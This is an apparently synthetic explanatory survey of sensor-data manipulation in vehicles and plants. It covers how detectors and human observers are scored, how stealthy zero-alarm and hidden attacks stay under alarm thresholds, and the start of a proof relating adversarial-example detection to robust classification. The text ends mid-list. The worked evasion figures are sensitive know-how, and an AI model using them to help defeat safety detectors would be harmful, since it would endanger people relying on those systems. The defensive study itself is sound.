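# Detecting subtle manipulation of sensor data: why automated detectors and human observers miss it

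## What sensor manipulation is and how detection is scored

Sensor manipulation is a deliberate change to what a sensor measures or reports, made to mislead the system that uses it. It threatens machines that act on sensor data with little human checking, such as self-driving cars, drones, aircraft on autopilot, ships, and chemical plants. For example, a self-driving car brakes when its camera and radar detect an obstacle. If someone alters the sensor data, the car may brake for no reason or keep driving when it should stop.

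Some sensor manipulation is easy to detect. Fu and Xu (2018), in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors*, show a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) that displays −1,409°F because radio waves have disturbed its circuit. That is 527 degrees Celsius below absolute zero, so a simple check for impossible values would reject it. Manipulation is harder to detect when the changes are small or ordinary enough to pass for noise, dirt or weather. Engineers have built automated detectors for these changes, and many systems also rely on a driver, pilot or plant operator to notice that something is wrong. Both detectors and people sometimes miss real manipulation and sometimes raise false alarms, and the rate of either error means little without the other.

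### From the physical world to an action

When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign falls on the camera's image sensor. There a transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one, produces a weak and noisy voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, a converter turns the result into numbers, and a communication interface sends them out. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe this layout as typical of modern sensors. In the newer car designs that Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025) survey in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, the numbers then pass to a zonal controller, which serves all the sensors in one part of the vehicle, and on to a central computer. There a neural network labels the sign, planning software produces a plan to stop, and a control program applies the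 brakes.

*Spoofing* corrupts the data at its source by sending the sensor a false physical signal. The signal may be of the kind the sensor is designed to receive, such as a counterfeit transmission for GNSS (global navigation satellite system, the family that includes GPS), or of a kind the designer never considered. Microphones, for example, respond to ultrasound and even to modulated laser light, and the tiny vibrating parts inside motion sensors respond to sound at their resonant frequency. Xiao and colleagues gather many such cases and distinguish spoofing, which yields "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements", from jamming, which overwhelms the sensor with noise until it gives no usable measurement.

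Spoofing works because light, sound and radio waves in the environment carry no proof of origin. The transducer converts a fake signal exactly as it converts a genuine one, and *Sensor Security* (2022) points out that the controller cannot authenticate the signal it receives. Cryptography can protect the digital messages between devices, but a secure processor will still sign a false reading. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes that the sensor itself stays exposed, as does the wiring between the sensor and the converter.

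In *false data injection*, the attacker changes the readings after the sensor produces them, for instance on the vehicle's internal network. Cryptographic authentication does help against this attack, provided the attacker has not taken over a device that holds the keys.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The term describes how the attacker chose the change, but not where it enters the system. An attacker with access to the image data can add the perturbation to the pixels, which is a form of false data injection. An attacker without that access can print it on a sticker and put it on a stop sign. The camera then records the altered sign correctly, and the error arises in the neural network. Xiao and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey because the attacks exploit no weakness of the sensor.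 The distinction matters little for passengers. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the output of the perception software feeds straight into planning and control, so one wrong label can affect braking, and later steps may amplify the error.

### How an attack differs from a fault

Sensors also develop faults without tampering, as when thermometers drift, lenses get dirty or connectors corrode. Engineers had methods for finding such faults long before they worried about attackers, and many of today's manipulation detectors are based on those methods. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, describe a shift in control theory from designing against haphazard disturbances to designing against a strategic opponent who looks for weaknesses.

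If a detector finds 95% of drifting thermometers this year, it will probably find about 95% next year, because faults do not adapt to the detector. Such a rate does not carry over to an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the detector and designs the manipulation to evade it. Fu and Xu write that the adversary controls the probability distribution of the errors and can introduce them after the engineers have finished verifying the system.

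Many industrial plants still rely on fixed rules, such as an alarm that sounds when the pressure in a vessel passes a set value. These rules work well against a burst valve, but Hashemi and colleagues consider them of little to no value against a careful attacker, who can raise the real pressure while reporting a normal one.

Real readings can also look false. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that its quality-control algorithm had been discarding real measurements from a temperature station in Alaska because the climate there had changed faster than the algorithm allowed for. Fu and Xu cite the case to show how hard self-checking is even when nobody is tampering with the data. A detector compares readings with expected values, so it can't determine whether a discrepancy was intentional.

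### Three meanings of "subtle"

Researchers use "subtle" or "stealthy" for three different properties, and evidence about one of them is often silent on the rest.

A manipulation can be small relative to the sensor's noise. Suppose a radar measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical random error of 30 centimetres. If an attacker adds 20 centimetres to the measurement, the change falls within the normal range of error. Whether a change is small in this sense doesn't depend on human eyesight, because the driver never sees the measurement.

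In research on images, a subtle manipulation is usually one too small for a person to see. The attacker must keep the change below a perturbation size ε, so that ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ < ε, where *x*₀ is the original image, *x* is the altered one, and ‖·‖ is a stated measure of distance. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tabulate attacks for which a common limit is 0.03 per pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. They report success rates of 90 to 99% for the standard iterative attacks at that size.

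A manipulation can also be in plain view and arouse no suspicion. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) introduced a road patch, shaded to resemble dirt, that makes a car's automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. Because anyone could see the patch, the paper's survey asked 100 people about their decisions to take over the driving. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes the aim of such an attack as an object that "appears as normal/seemingly-benign for human drivers". Lopez Pellicer and colleagues write that people may take physical alterations for decoration, urban art or vandalism.

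The dirty patch is a very large change by the pixel measure. A change of 8 brightness levels across a whole image may escape every human viewer and still stand out clearly in a statistical test of the camera's noise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports searching for a real product or system in which an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input, and finding no compelling example. Attackers gain something from invisibility, such as deniability or more time before discovery, but they can usually do without it. This is a judgement from a survey of scenarios and not a measurement, but it is still a good reason to treat results on invisible perturbations mainly as evidence about the models, and to look elsewhere for evidence about what drivers and operators would notice.

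### Residuals, thresholds and the two errors

An *anomaly detector* flags anything unusual as suspect. It can in principle catch new kinds of attack, which a detector that searches for the marks of known attacks would miss, but it also flags genuine events that nobody has seen before.

For physical systems the usual anomaly detector works by prediction. Hashemi and colleagues set out the steps. A mathematical model of the system, together with past readings, gives a predicted value for the next reading. The *residual* is the difference between the reading that arrives and the prediction:

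*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

The detector then turns the residual into a score that allows for normal variation. For one sensor whose residual has standard deviation σ, the score is *s* = *r*²/σ². For several sensors, it is *s* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*, where the matrix Σ describes how their residuals ordinarily vary together. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a *threshold* α.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unmanipulated inputs that raise an alarm. The *miss rate* is the share of manipulated inputs that raise none. Hashemi and colleagues show that when the noise follows a bell curve, the designer can calculate the alarm threshold directly from the false-alarm rate they will accept. That rate cannot be zero, because the bell curve has no upper limit and noise alone will eventually cross any threshold.

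If the radar's residual has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 10.8, which corresponds to a residual of about 99 centimetres. When an attacker adds 50 centimetres to a reading, noise pushes the residual past 99 centimetres only about 5% of the time, so the detector misses about 95% of such readings. Lowering the threshold to 3.84, or 59 centimetres, reduces the miss rate to about 62% but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%. These figures assume the attacker picks 50 centimetres without knowing the threshold. An attacker who knows it can keep every score below it, which is the idea behind a stealthy attack.

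Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. Plotting the share of manipulations caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The area is convenient for comparing detectors, but it covers all false-alarm rates, including the many at which a detector would be useless in a vehicle.

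### Scoring a human observer

A person who watches a screen or a road can be right or wrong in the same ways as an automated detector, and psychologists score human observers using *signal detection theory*, which predates the engineering problem. The theory assumes that each scene gives the observer an impression of strangeness, which varies from one occasion to the next but is stronger on average when there is a manipulation. The observer says "attack" when the impression exceeds a personal criterion, which corresponds to the detector's threshold.

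This separates two things that a simple score mixes up. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impression with and without manipulation, in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written *c*, is the observer's willingness to say "attack". Both follow from the hit rate *H* (the share of manipulations caught, or one minus the miss rate) and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

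where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A negative *c* means a leaning towards "attack".

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from a memory test that applies unchanged to detecting sensor manipulation. One participant says "yes" to 84% of the true cases and 16% of the false ones, and another says "yes" to 98% and 50%. Both have a *d*′ of 2, which means they discriminate equally well. Percent correct makes the first look better, at 84% against 74%, only because the second is more willing to say "yes".

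*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also gives an example with a *d*′ of 2, with the criterion half a standard deviation above the average for noise alone. The other rows below use the same two curves with the criterion in different places.

| Criterion (standard deviations above the noise average) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
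| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

As the last row shows, an observer or detector that is 84% correct will miss six out of seven manipulations if the false-alarm rate must be one in a thousand.

The separation is also useful in practice, because the two failings need different remedies. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in bias, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining instead. A driver who has never met an attack in thousands of hours may likewise notice the oddity and still not call it an attack. Researchers who show people only manipulated scenes cannot distinguish this reluctance from a failure to see the oddity. Wixted calls testing with only one kind of item a surprisingly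 common mistake.

The formula for *d*′ assumes that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, but real data often do not. The area under the ROC curve depends less on that assumption, and Wixted considers it the more robust measure for applied work.

### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know the chance that it is real. That chance depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all inputs that are manipulated.

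Suppose a detector checks 10 camera frames a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame. It checks 36,000 frames an hour, so it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If one hour of driving in 100,000 contains an attack, there are 3.6 million false alarms for every attack. Even if the attack lasts the full hour and the detector flags all 36,000 frames, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

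*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for computer networks. It imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less, since dropping it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Because attacks are rare, silence is nearly always correct whatever the quality of the detector, and a device that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records.

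Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop responding long before the false alarms became too many to investigate. He had no experiments on computer security, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless.

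One way to reduce false alarms is to have the car respond only after three alarms in a row. If the errors on successive frames are independent, the chance of a false response at any given frame is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. With 36,000 frames an hour and one attack every 100,000 hours, that leaves about 3.6 false responses per attack, a million times fewer than before. The rule misses attacks that affect only one or two frames, but this looks like a small drawback compared with the drop in false alarms.

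This result holds only if false alarms in successive frames are independent. Low sun can shine into a camera for several seconds, and a frame taken a tenth of a second after a glaring one shows the same glare. Once the first frame has raised a false alarm, the chance that the next one does too is far higher than 0.1% and may be close to 100%. If all 36 false alarms in an hour come from a single 3.6-second spell of glare, the false-alarm rate per frame is still 0.1%, but the third glaring frame triggers the car's response. This happens once in every hour of driving, so there are 100,000 false responses per attack instead of 3.6.

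To avoid reacting to that glare, the car would have to wait for more than 36 alarms in a row before responding, and at 100 kilometres an hour it would travel 100 metres in that time. Wet roads, tunnel exits and a smear on the lens also produce runs of errors. The per-frame rate that laboratories usually publish does not distinguish scattered errors from clustered ones, so estimating how a detector would behave in service requires many hours of ordinary, continuous driving.

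## Theory: how a manipulation stays below the alarm threshold

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can choose a false reading whose residual falls just below it. One such reading does little harm, because ordinary noise often produces residuals of the same size, but the harm builds up with repetition. A detector usually bases its predictions on an estimate that is updated with sensor readings. A run of slightly false readings therefore shifts both the estimate and the next prediction, so the attacker can move the next reading further from the truth without increasing the residual.

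### From a prediction to an alarm

The program that supplies the predictions is a *state estimator*. It keeps a running estimate *x̂* of the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. Hashemi and colleagues use the standard kind, the Kalman filter, which repeats the same steps at every time *k*:

1. It computes the reading *ŷ*ₖ that it expects from the current estimate.
2. It subtracts this from the reading that arrives, including anything an attacker has added, to get the residual *r*ₖ.
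3. It moves the estimate forward in time and corrects it by a fraction *L* of the residual:

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = *F x̂*ₖ + *G u*ₖ + *L r*ₖ

Here *F* describes how the system develops by itself, *u*ₖ is the control command and *G* is its effect. The designer chooses *L* to minimize the average squared error of the estimate when nobody is tampering. *L* is small for a noisy sensor, so that no single reading moves the estimate far.

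The detector described earlier is called a *chi-squared detector*. It compares only the score *s*ₖ of each new residual with the threshold α, so earlier scores do not affect the result.

A *CUSUM detector* (short for cumulative sum) adds the scores up. Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, give the rule as

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *s*ₖ − *b*)

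When the total *S* passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. In normal operation the average score equals the number of sensors, so the designer sets the allowance *b* slightly above that number to keep the total falling back toward zero. Bonczek and Bezzo set it 10% above. A small but lasting excess over *b*, which the chi-squared detector misses, makes the CUSUM total climb.

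### A parked vehicle that appears to move

Suppose a parked vehicle receives one position reading a second, the residual has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the filter corrects its estimate by one tenth of each residual. The vehicle is not moving, so *F* is 1 and there is no control command. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-squared threshold is 3.84, which corresponds to a residual of 1.96 metres.

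The attacker's first false reading lies just under 1.96 metres east of the predicted position. It triggers no alarm, and the filter moves its estimate 19.6 centimetres east. The second false reading lies the same distance east of the new prediction, about 2.16 metres from the truth. After a minute of such readings, the estimate is about 12 metres off and the latest reading about 13.5 metres off, but no residual has crossed the limit.

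Hashemi and colleagues define a *zero-alarm attack* as any sequence of false readings that keeps the score at or below the alarm threshold α at every step. To carry it out, the attacker cancels the residual the real reading would have produced and substitutes one they choose.

The limit depends on the false-alarm rate that the designer accepted:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Largest residual without an alarm | Shift of the estimate per minute |
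|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,320 | 1.96 m | 11.8 m |
| 1% | 864 | 2.58 m | 15.5 m |
| 0.1% | 86 | 3.29 m | 19.7 m |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 4.42 m | 26.5 m |

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) describes a dilemma in tuning such detectors, because fewer false alarms typically leave room for more harm. In this example, however, cutting false alarms by a factor of 5,000 only a little more than doubles the attacker's drift, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so quickly. A designer who needs very few false alarms can accept this increase, provided the noise really does follow a bell curve.

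How far the error can grow depends on the system. For the parked vehicle, where *F* is 1, nothing pulls the estimate back, so it drifts for as long as the attack lasts. A tank whose level returns towards normal by itself is safer. If its *F* is 0.9, the same attack produces an error that levels off at 1.96 metres. *F* exceeds 1 in a system that topples unless a controller keeps balancing it. Hashemi and colleagues note that a zero-alarm attack can make the error in such a system grow without limit, and they restrict their analysis to systems that are stable when left alone.

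The parked vehicle has not moved. A false position estimate causes physical harm only if a controller acts on it. A drone holding its position would respond to an apparent drift of 12 metres east by flying 12 metres west, and its instruments would show it in place throughout. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulate an attacker who slowly falsifies the level readings from a chemical reactor. The controller lets in more and more liquid to compensate, and the reactor overflows about 34 hours after the attack began. The chi-squared detector raises no alarm before the level crosses its safety limit.

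A CUSUM detector does better against the attack on the parked vehicle. A constant residual of 1.96 metres gives a score of 3.84 every second, so with an allowance of 1.1 the total climbs by 2.74 per reading. It passes a threshold of 40 after 15 readings, when the estimate is about 3 metres off. An attacker who knows about the CUSUM detector can still avoid it by keeping the average score at 1.1, which means a residual of 1.05 metres and a drift of 6.3 metres a minute. CUSUM therefore roughly halves the lasting drift. Raising its threshold to reduce false alarms also does less harm, because it lets the attacker add some extra error once, at the start, but doesn't permanently speed up the drift.

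All these figures assume a very well-informed attacker. Hashemi and colleagues assume the attacker perfectly knows the system's equations, the filter, the control commands and the detector, and can read and overwrite every sensor at every step. They defend this as designing for the worst case. The figures are upper limits on the harm and don't show how often real attackers come near them.

### Why the alarms may have to continue

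A zero-alarm attack is flawed because it also eliminates the detector's normal false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and one reading a second, the parked vehicle's detector normally raises three false alarms a minute. The chance of two minutes passing without one is only about 1 in 500. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the detector does not monitor its own alarm rate, but that an operator might notice the change.

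They raise this possibility but do not test it on people, and it becomes less plausible as the false-alarm rate falls, because long silences become normal. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, alarms normally come about 17 minutes apart. A silence as improbable as those two minutes would have to last an hour and 42 minutes, by which time the estimate would be 2 kilometres off.

An attacker who still worries about silence can use what Hashemi and colleagues call a *hidden attack*. Here the false readings cross the threshold exactly as often as noise normally does:

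Pr(*s*ₖ > α) = *A*

where *A* is the normal false-alarm rate. An operator who counts alarms finds the usual number, so the count gives no reason for suspicion.

Hidden attacks can also do more damage. The chi-squared detector records only whether a score crosses the threshold, not by how much, so the readings that cross it can be as false as the attacker likes. In principle, this removes any limit on the harm. Hashemi and colleagues tested this effect by simulating a small two-sensor system with a 5% false-alarm rate. They put 95% of the scores right at the threshold and the other 5% at various distances above it. The set of states the attacker could reach grew noticeably only when those higher scores were 10 or 100 times the threshold.

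On the parked vehicle, the same choices would produce three residuals a minute, each of 6.2 or 19.6 metres, and the drift would rise from 12 metres a minute to 13 or 17. A second alarm with a much higher threshold would stop this with almost no false alarms, because bell-curve noise produces a residual of 6.2 standard deviations less than once in a billion readings. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a single threshold cannot constrain the attacker, and call for combining detectors or developing new ones.

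### Looking for order in the noise

During the zero-alarm attack, the vehicle's score is 3.84 every second. Normal scores vary widely, and half of them are below 0.45. Counting how many scores fall above and below 0.45 would expose the attack, even though no single score raises an alarm.

Bonczek and Bezzo built a detector called CUSIGN on this idea. A counter goes up by one when the score is above its normal median and down by one when it is below, but never below zero. When the counter reaches 2, it raises an internal alarm and resets. A second counter does the same for low scores. With random noise, each counter reaches its limit in one reading out of six on average. The detector tracks this rate over roughly the last hundred readings and reports an attack if the rate falls outside 9.9% to 23.5%, which is three standard deviations either side of normal.

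In the parked-vehicle example every score is above the median, so the first counter would reach its limit at every second reading. The tracked rate would leave the band after about 23 readings, with the estimate 4.5 metres off. Bonczek and Bezzo tested CUSIGN in a simulation of a small ground robot, using two attacks on its speed sensor designed to evade CUSUM. In both cases CUSUM's alarm rate stayed normal while CUSIGN's left the band. The attacks did not take CUSIGN into account, so the result shows that it can detect attacks that CUSUM misses, but not how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

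CUSIGN counts signs and ignores size, as Bonczek and Bezzo acknowledge. An attacker can flip a coin for each reading and use a residual just under 1.96 metres for heads and just under 0.67 metres for tails. Half the scores then fall below the median, in random order, and neither the chi-squared detector nor CUSIGN raises an alarm. The estimate still moves 7.9 metres a minute, about two thirds of the original drift.

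*Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) compares each score with the one before. The test checks whether the jumps between scores have the expected size and whether the scores switch between rising and falling often enough. Among three random values in a row, the middle one is the highest or the lowest in four of the six possible orders, so the direction should change two thirds of the time. In simulations, one attack bunched the scores and another arranged them in a pattern. Both evaded the chi-squared, CUSUM and CUSIGN detectors, but the new test caught the first by the size of the jumps and the second by the changes of direction. The paper also sets out the conditions an attacker must meet to evade the new test, and recommends adding it to the older detectors rather than replacing them.

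These tests cannot distinguish positive residuals from negative ones, because the score is a square and residuals of +1 metre and −1 metre give the same value. An attacker can draw each residual from the normal bell curve and drop the minus signs. The scores then behave exactly as they would without an attack, so no test that uses only the scores can reveal it, however elaborate. The average residual is 0.8 metres, which moves the vehicle's estimate 4.8 metres a minute. A test on the sign of the residual would catch this quickly, because ten positive residuals in a row occur by chance once in 1,024 tries.

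### Limits that apply to every detector

The attacker can also pass that test by including some negative residuals. Each new test leaves the attacker fewer false readings to choose from, which raises the question of how much harm the attacker could still do against the best possible detector.

Some attacks would be undetectable even if the sensors had no noise. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an attack as undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings without an attack, starting from a different state. Suppose an attacker shifts the readings of the vehicle's only position sensor by 10 metres from the moment the vehicle starts up. The readings are then identical to those of an unattacked vehicle that started 10 metres away, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. The theory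 assumes the strongest possible attacker, who knows the system's equations and its full state, but this example requires hardly any knowledge.

Hashemi and colleagues say that detectors cannot catch such attacks and that a different kind of countermeasure is needed. One is an extra sensor that the attacker cannot alter, because it changes which sets of readings are possible. Another is a *watermark*, a small random signal that the defender adds to the control commands. Its effect should then appear in genuine readings. Azzam and colleagues note that adding sensors to an existing plant is often hard and expensive, and that a watermark strong enough to be useful may disturb the process more than is acceptable in a safety-critical plant. A watermark also fails if the attacker can read the actual commands, as in the zero-alarm analysis, and so can add the expected effect to the false readings.

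Noise makes detectability a matter of degree. In *Security in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2015) measure stealthiness by the statistical distance between what the defender observes with and without the attack. Their attacker replaces the control signal and knows the system's equations and noise statistics, but the measure applies equally to false sensor readings. It does not depend on which detector the defender uses. When the distance is zero, no test can do better than guessing, but when it is positive, evidence of the attack accumulates with every reading.

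If the noise follows a bell curve and an attack shifts the average residual by μ standard deviations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and attacked residuals is μ²/2 per reading. After *N* readings, the best test has a sensitivity of *d*′ = μ√*N*. Psychologists use the same measure, *d*′, to score human observers.

This applies even to an attacker who knows almost nothing. The attacker adds a slowly growing offset to the vehicle's position readings, without reading the sensor or calculating each residual. The filter follows the offset with a small lag, so the residual settles at a constant average. The table shows the share of readings that raise an alarm at the 5% threshold, and the time the best test needs to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a miss rate of 50%.

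| Growth of the offset | Average residual | Readings that raise an alarm | Time the best test needs | Offset by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m per minute | 0.5 m | 7.9% | 52 seconds | 2.6 m |
| 1 m per minute | 0.17 m | 5.3% | 6 minutes | 6 m |
| 0.1 m per minute | 0.017 m | 5.0% | 9.5 hours | 57 m |

The chi-squared detector is far from the best. Under an attack of a metre a minute, its alarm rate barely changes, whereas the best test detects the attack in six minutes. But the last column shows that an attacker gains by going slower. An attack one tenth as fast takes about a hundred times as long to detect, so it achieves about ten times the displacement.

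Even these times are optimistic, because the best test requires the attack's start time and direction to be known in advance. It also relies on the genuine residuals averaging zero to within a couple of centimetres for hours, and real sensors often drift by more than that without an attack. In practice, detection of very slow manipulation is therefore limited by how well the engineers know their own sensors.

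### Choosing a threshold with an attacker in mind

Knowledge of the noise matters for the threshold too. The usual calculation of α from the false-alarm rate assumes a bell curve. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, drop this assumption and require only that the designer know the variance. The average score then equals the number of sensors *p*, whatever the shape of the noise. With one sensor, no more than one score in 20 can exceed 20, or the average would be above 1. In general, the threshold

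α = *p*/*A*

keeps the false-alarm rate at or below *A* for every possible shape.

Renganathan and colleagues compared the usual and robust thresholds in a two-sensor simulation, with a target false alarm rate of 5% and 100,000 trials for each kind of noise. With bell-curve noise, the usual threshold gave 5% false alarms and the robust threshold gave none. With heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are more common, the usual threshold gave 29.81% and the robust threshold 0.83%.

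Heavy tails alone do not seem to explain a figure as high as 29.81%. A direct calculation gives about 6% for residuals with the same heavy-tailed distribution and exactly the variance the detector assumed. The simulated noise probably had a larger variance as well. Underestimating the variance is a realistic mistake, but the robust threshold does not guarantee against it, because its formula covers only errors about the distribution's shape.

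A robust threshold gives the attacker much more room. On the parked vehicle, guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate raises the limit from 1.96 to 4.47 metres and the possible drift from 12 to 27 metres a minute. Guaranteeing a 0.1% rate raises the limit to 31.6 metres and allows a drift of 190 metres a minute, nearly ten times the bell-curve figure. Reducing false alarms therefore increases the possible harm much more sharply than it does under the bell curve. Renganathan and colleagues expect that knowing more about the noise would help, and Gauss's inequality suggests how much. If the designer also knows that the noise has a single peak at zero, the 5% limit falls from 4.47 to 2.98 metres. Measuring the noise carefully may therefore limit an attacker more than using a cleverer detector.

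In another approach, from Umsonst and colleagues, the defender switches at random between several thresholds. The attacker knows the thresholds and their probabilities but not which one is active, and gains nothing if caught. For the parked vehicle, the defender might switch between the thresholds with false-alarm rates of 5% and 0.1%. An attacker who stays under the 5% threshold's lower limit can count on about 12 metres of drift a minute. One who aims for the 0.1% threshold's higher limit gets 20 metres, but only if that threshold is active. If it is active 60% of the time, both plans yield 12 metres on average. The attacker then does no better than against the 5% threshold alone, while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.1%.

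Umsonst and colleagues simulate a system of four water tanks whose defender can switch among six detector settings, which range from one false alarm every 10 time steps to one every million. When all four tanks were equally likely targets, the best mix used the setting with the fewest false alarms half the time and never used the two most sensitive settings. They also prove that switching is worthwhile only if the harm expected from attacks is large enough compared with the burden of false alarms. Otherwise, the defender should always use the setting with the fewest false alarms. This is more likely when attacks are rare, because the expected harm is then lower, which is another form of the base-rate problem.

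Unlike a watermark, the method does not disturb control of the plant, but it relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that the attack finishes before the threshold next changes, which suits a factory that works in batches better than a vehicle on a long journey. The second is that detection ends the attacker's gain, which Umsonst and colleagues themselves describe as a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. With a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the parked vehicle's detector still raises more than one false alarm a minute, so operators are unlikely to treat the next alarm as proof of an attack. If they ignore it, the attacker who aims for the higher limit keeps the full 20 metres.

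Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a different game, in which the thresholds stay fixed and the attacker knows them. Their detector predicts each sensor's reading from those of the other sensors, so a false temperature has to agree with the pressures and flows around it. The attacker controls a limited number of sensors and seeks the largest change to a critical reading that triggers no alarm. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so Ghafouri and colleagues approximate it when the predictor is a neural network.

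The defender then tunes the thresholds against these attacks. An algorithm finds the sensor where an undetected attack would do the most harm and lowers its threshold. It raises the thresholds of the sensors where an attack would do the least harm, which keeps the total number of false alarms close to the original. Then it computes the attacker's new best response and repeats the process. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this significantly reduces the harm from stealthy attacks without appreciably increasing false alarms. The defender gives up sensitivity on the less critical sensors, so the method depends on judging correctly which readings matter. It also requires a lot of computation, and because the algorithm is a heuristic, it may not find the best thresholds.

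Azzam and colleagues assume that some stealthy attacks will go undetected, and try to warn operators when such an attack could succeed. Their program uses a model of the plant to calculate continuously whether an attacker could push the plant into an unsafe state without triggering an alarm, and how close to that state the plant might already be. Because the program allows for false readings, it can issue a warning even when a reactor's reported level is normal. In simulation, the warnings came well before a stealthy attack could cause damage, which would give operators time to save evidence or move the plant to a safer condition. The system takes considerable human effort to set up, and a warning does not show that anyone is attacking. A plant that has to run close to its limits may therefore produce warnings on many days when nothing is wrong.

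## Theory: why detecting a perturbed input is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly

A detector based on residuals has to predict the next reading. Engineers can predict a tank's level or a vehicle's position from equations, but no such equation gives the pixel values of the next camera frame. Researchers who protect image classifiers therefore look for other signs of tampering, such as odd statistics in a neural network's internal values. Detection seemed easier than correct classification to many of them, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, not work out what it originally showed.

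Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that withstands perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2, although the classifier is far too slow to use.

### Robust classification and robust detection

A classifier *f* gives every image a label. The attacker may replace an image *x*, whose true label is *y*, with any image *x̂* at a distance *d*(*x*, *x̂*) of at most ε. The classifier is robust on *x* if it gives the label *y* to *x* and to every one of those altered versions. A single wrong label among them counts as a failure. The *robust error* is the share of images on which the classifier fails:

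*R*(*f*, ε) = Pr( *f*(*x̂*) ≠ *y* for some *x̂* with *d*(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε )

Robust accuracy is one minus this error.

Tramèr's detector is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means that it rejects the image and raises an alarm. It is robust on *x* if it labels the unaltered *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version:

*R*det(*f*, ε) = Pr( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, or *f*(*x̂*) is neither *y* nor ⊥ for some *x̂* with *d*(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε )

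This differs from the miss rate because overlooking a perturbation isn't always an error. If the detector misses a perturbation but still classifies the stop sign correctly, the result counts as a success, since the attacker has gained nothing. A false alarm on an unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

### Building the slow classifier

The new classifier runs the detector on the input image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label, or guesses if there is none.

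To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at size ε on an image *x*, and the attacker changes *x* into some *x̂* at most ε/2 away.

1. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is correct, because *x̂* lies within ε of *x*.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the search begins. It cannot come up empty, because the original *x* lies within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts *x*.
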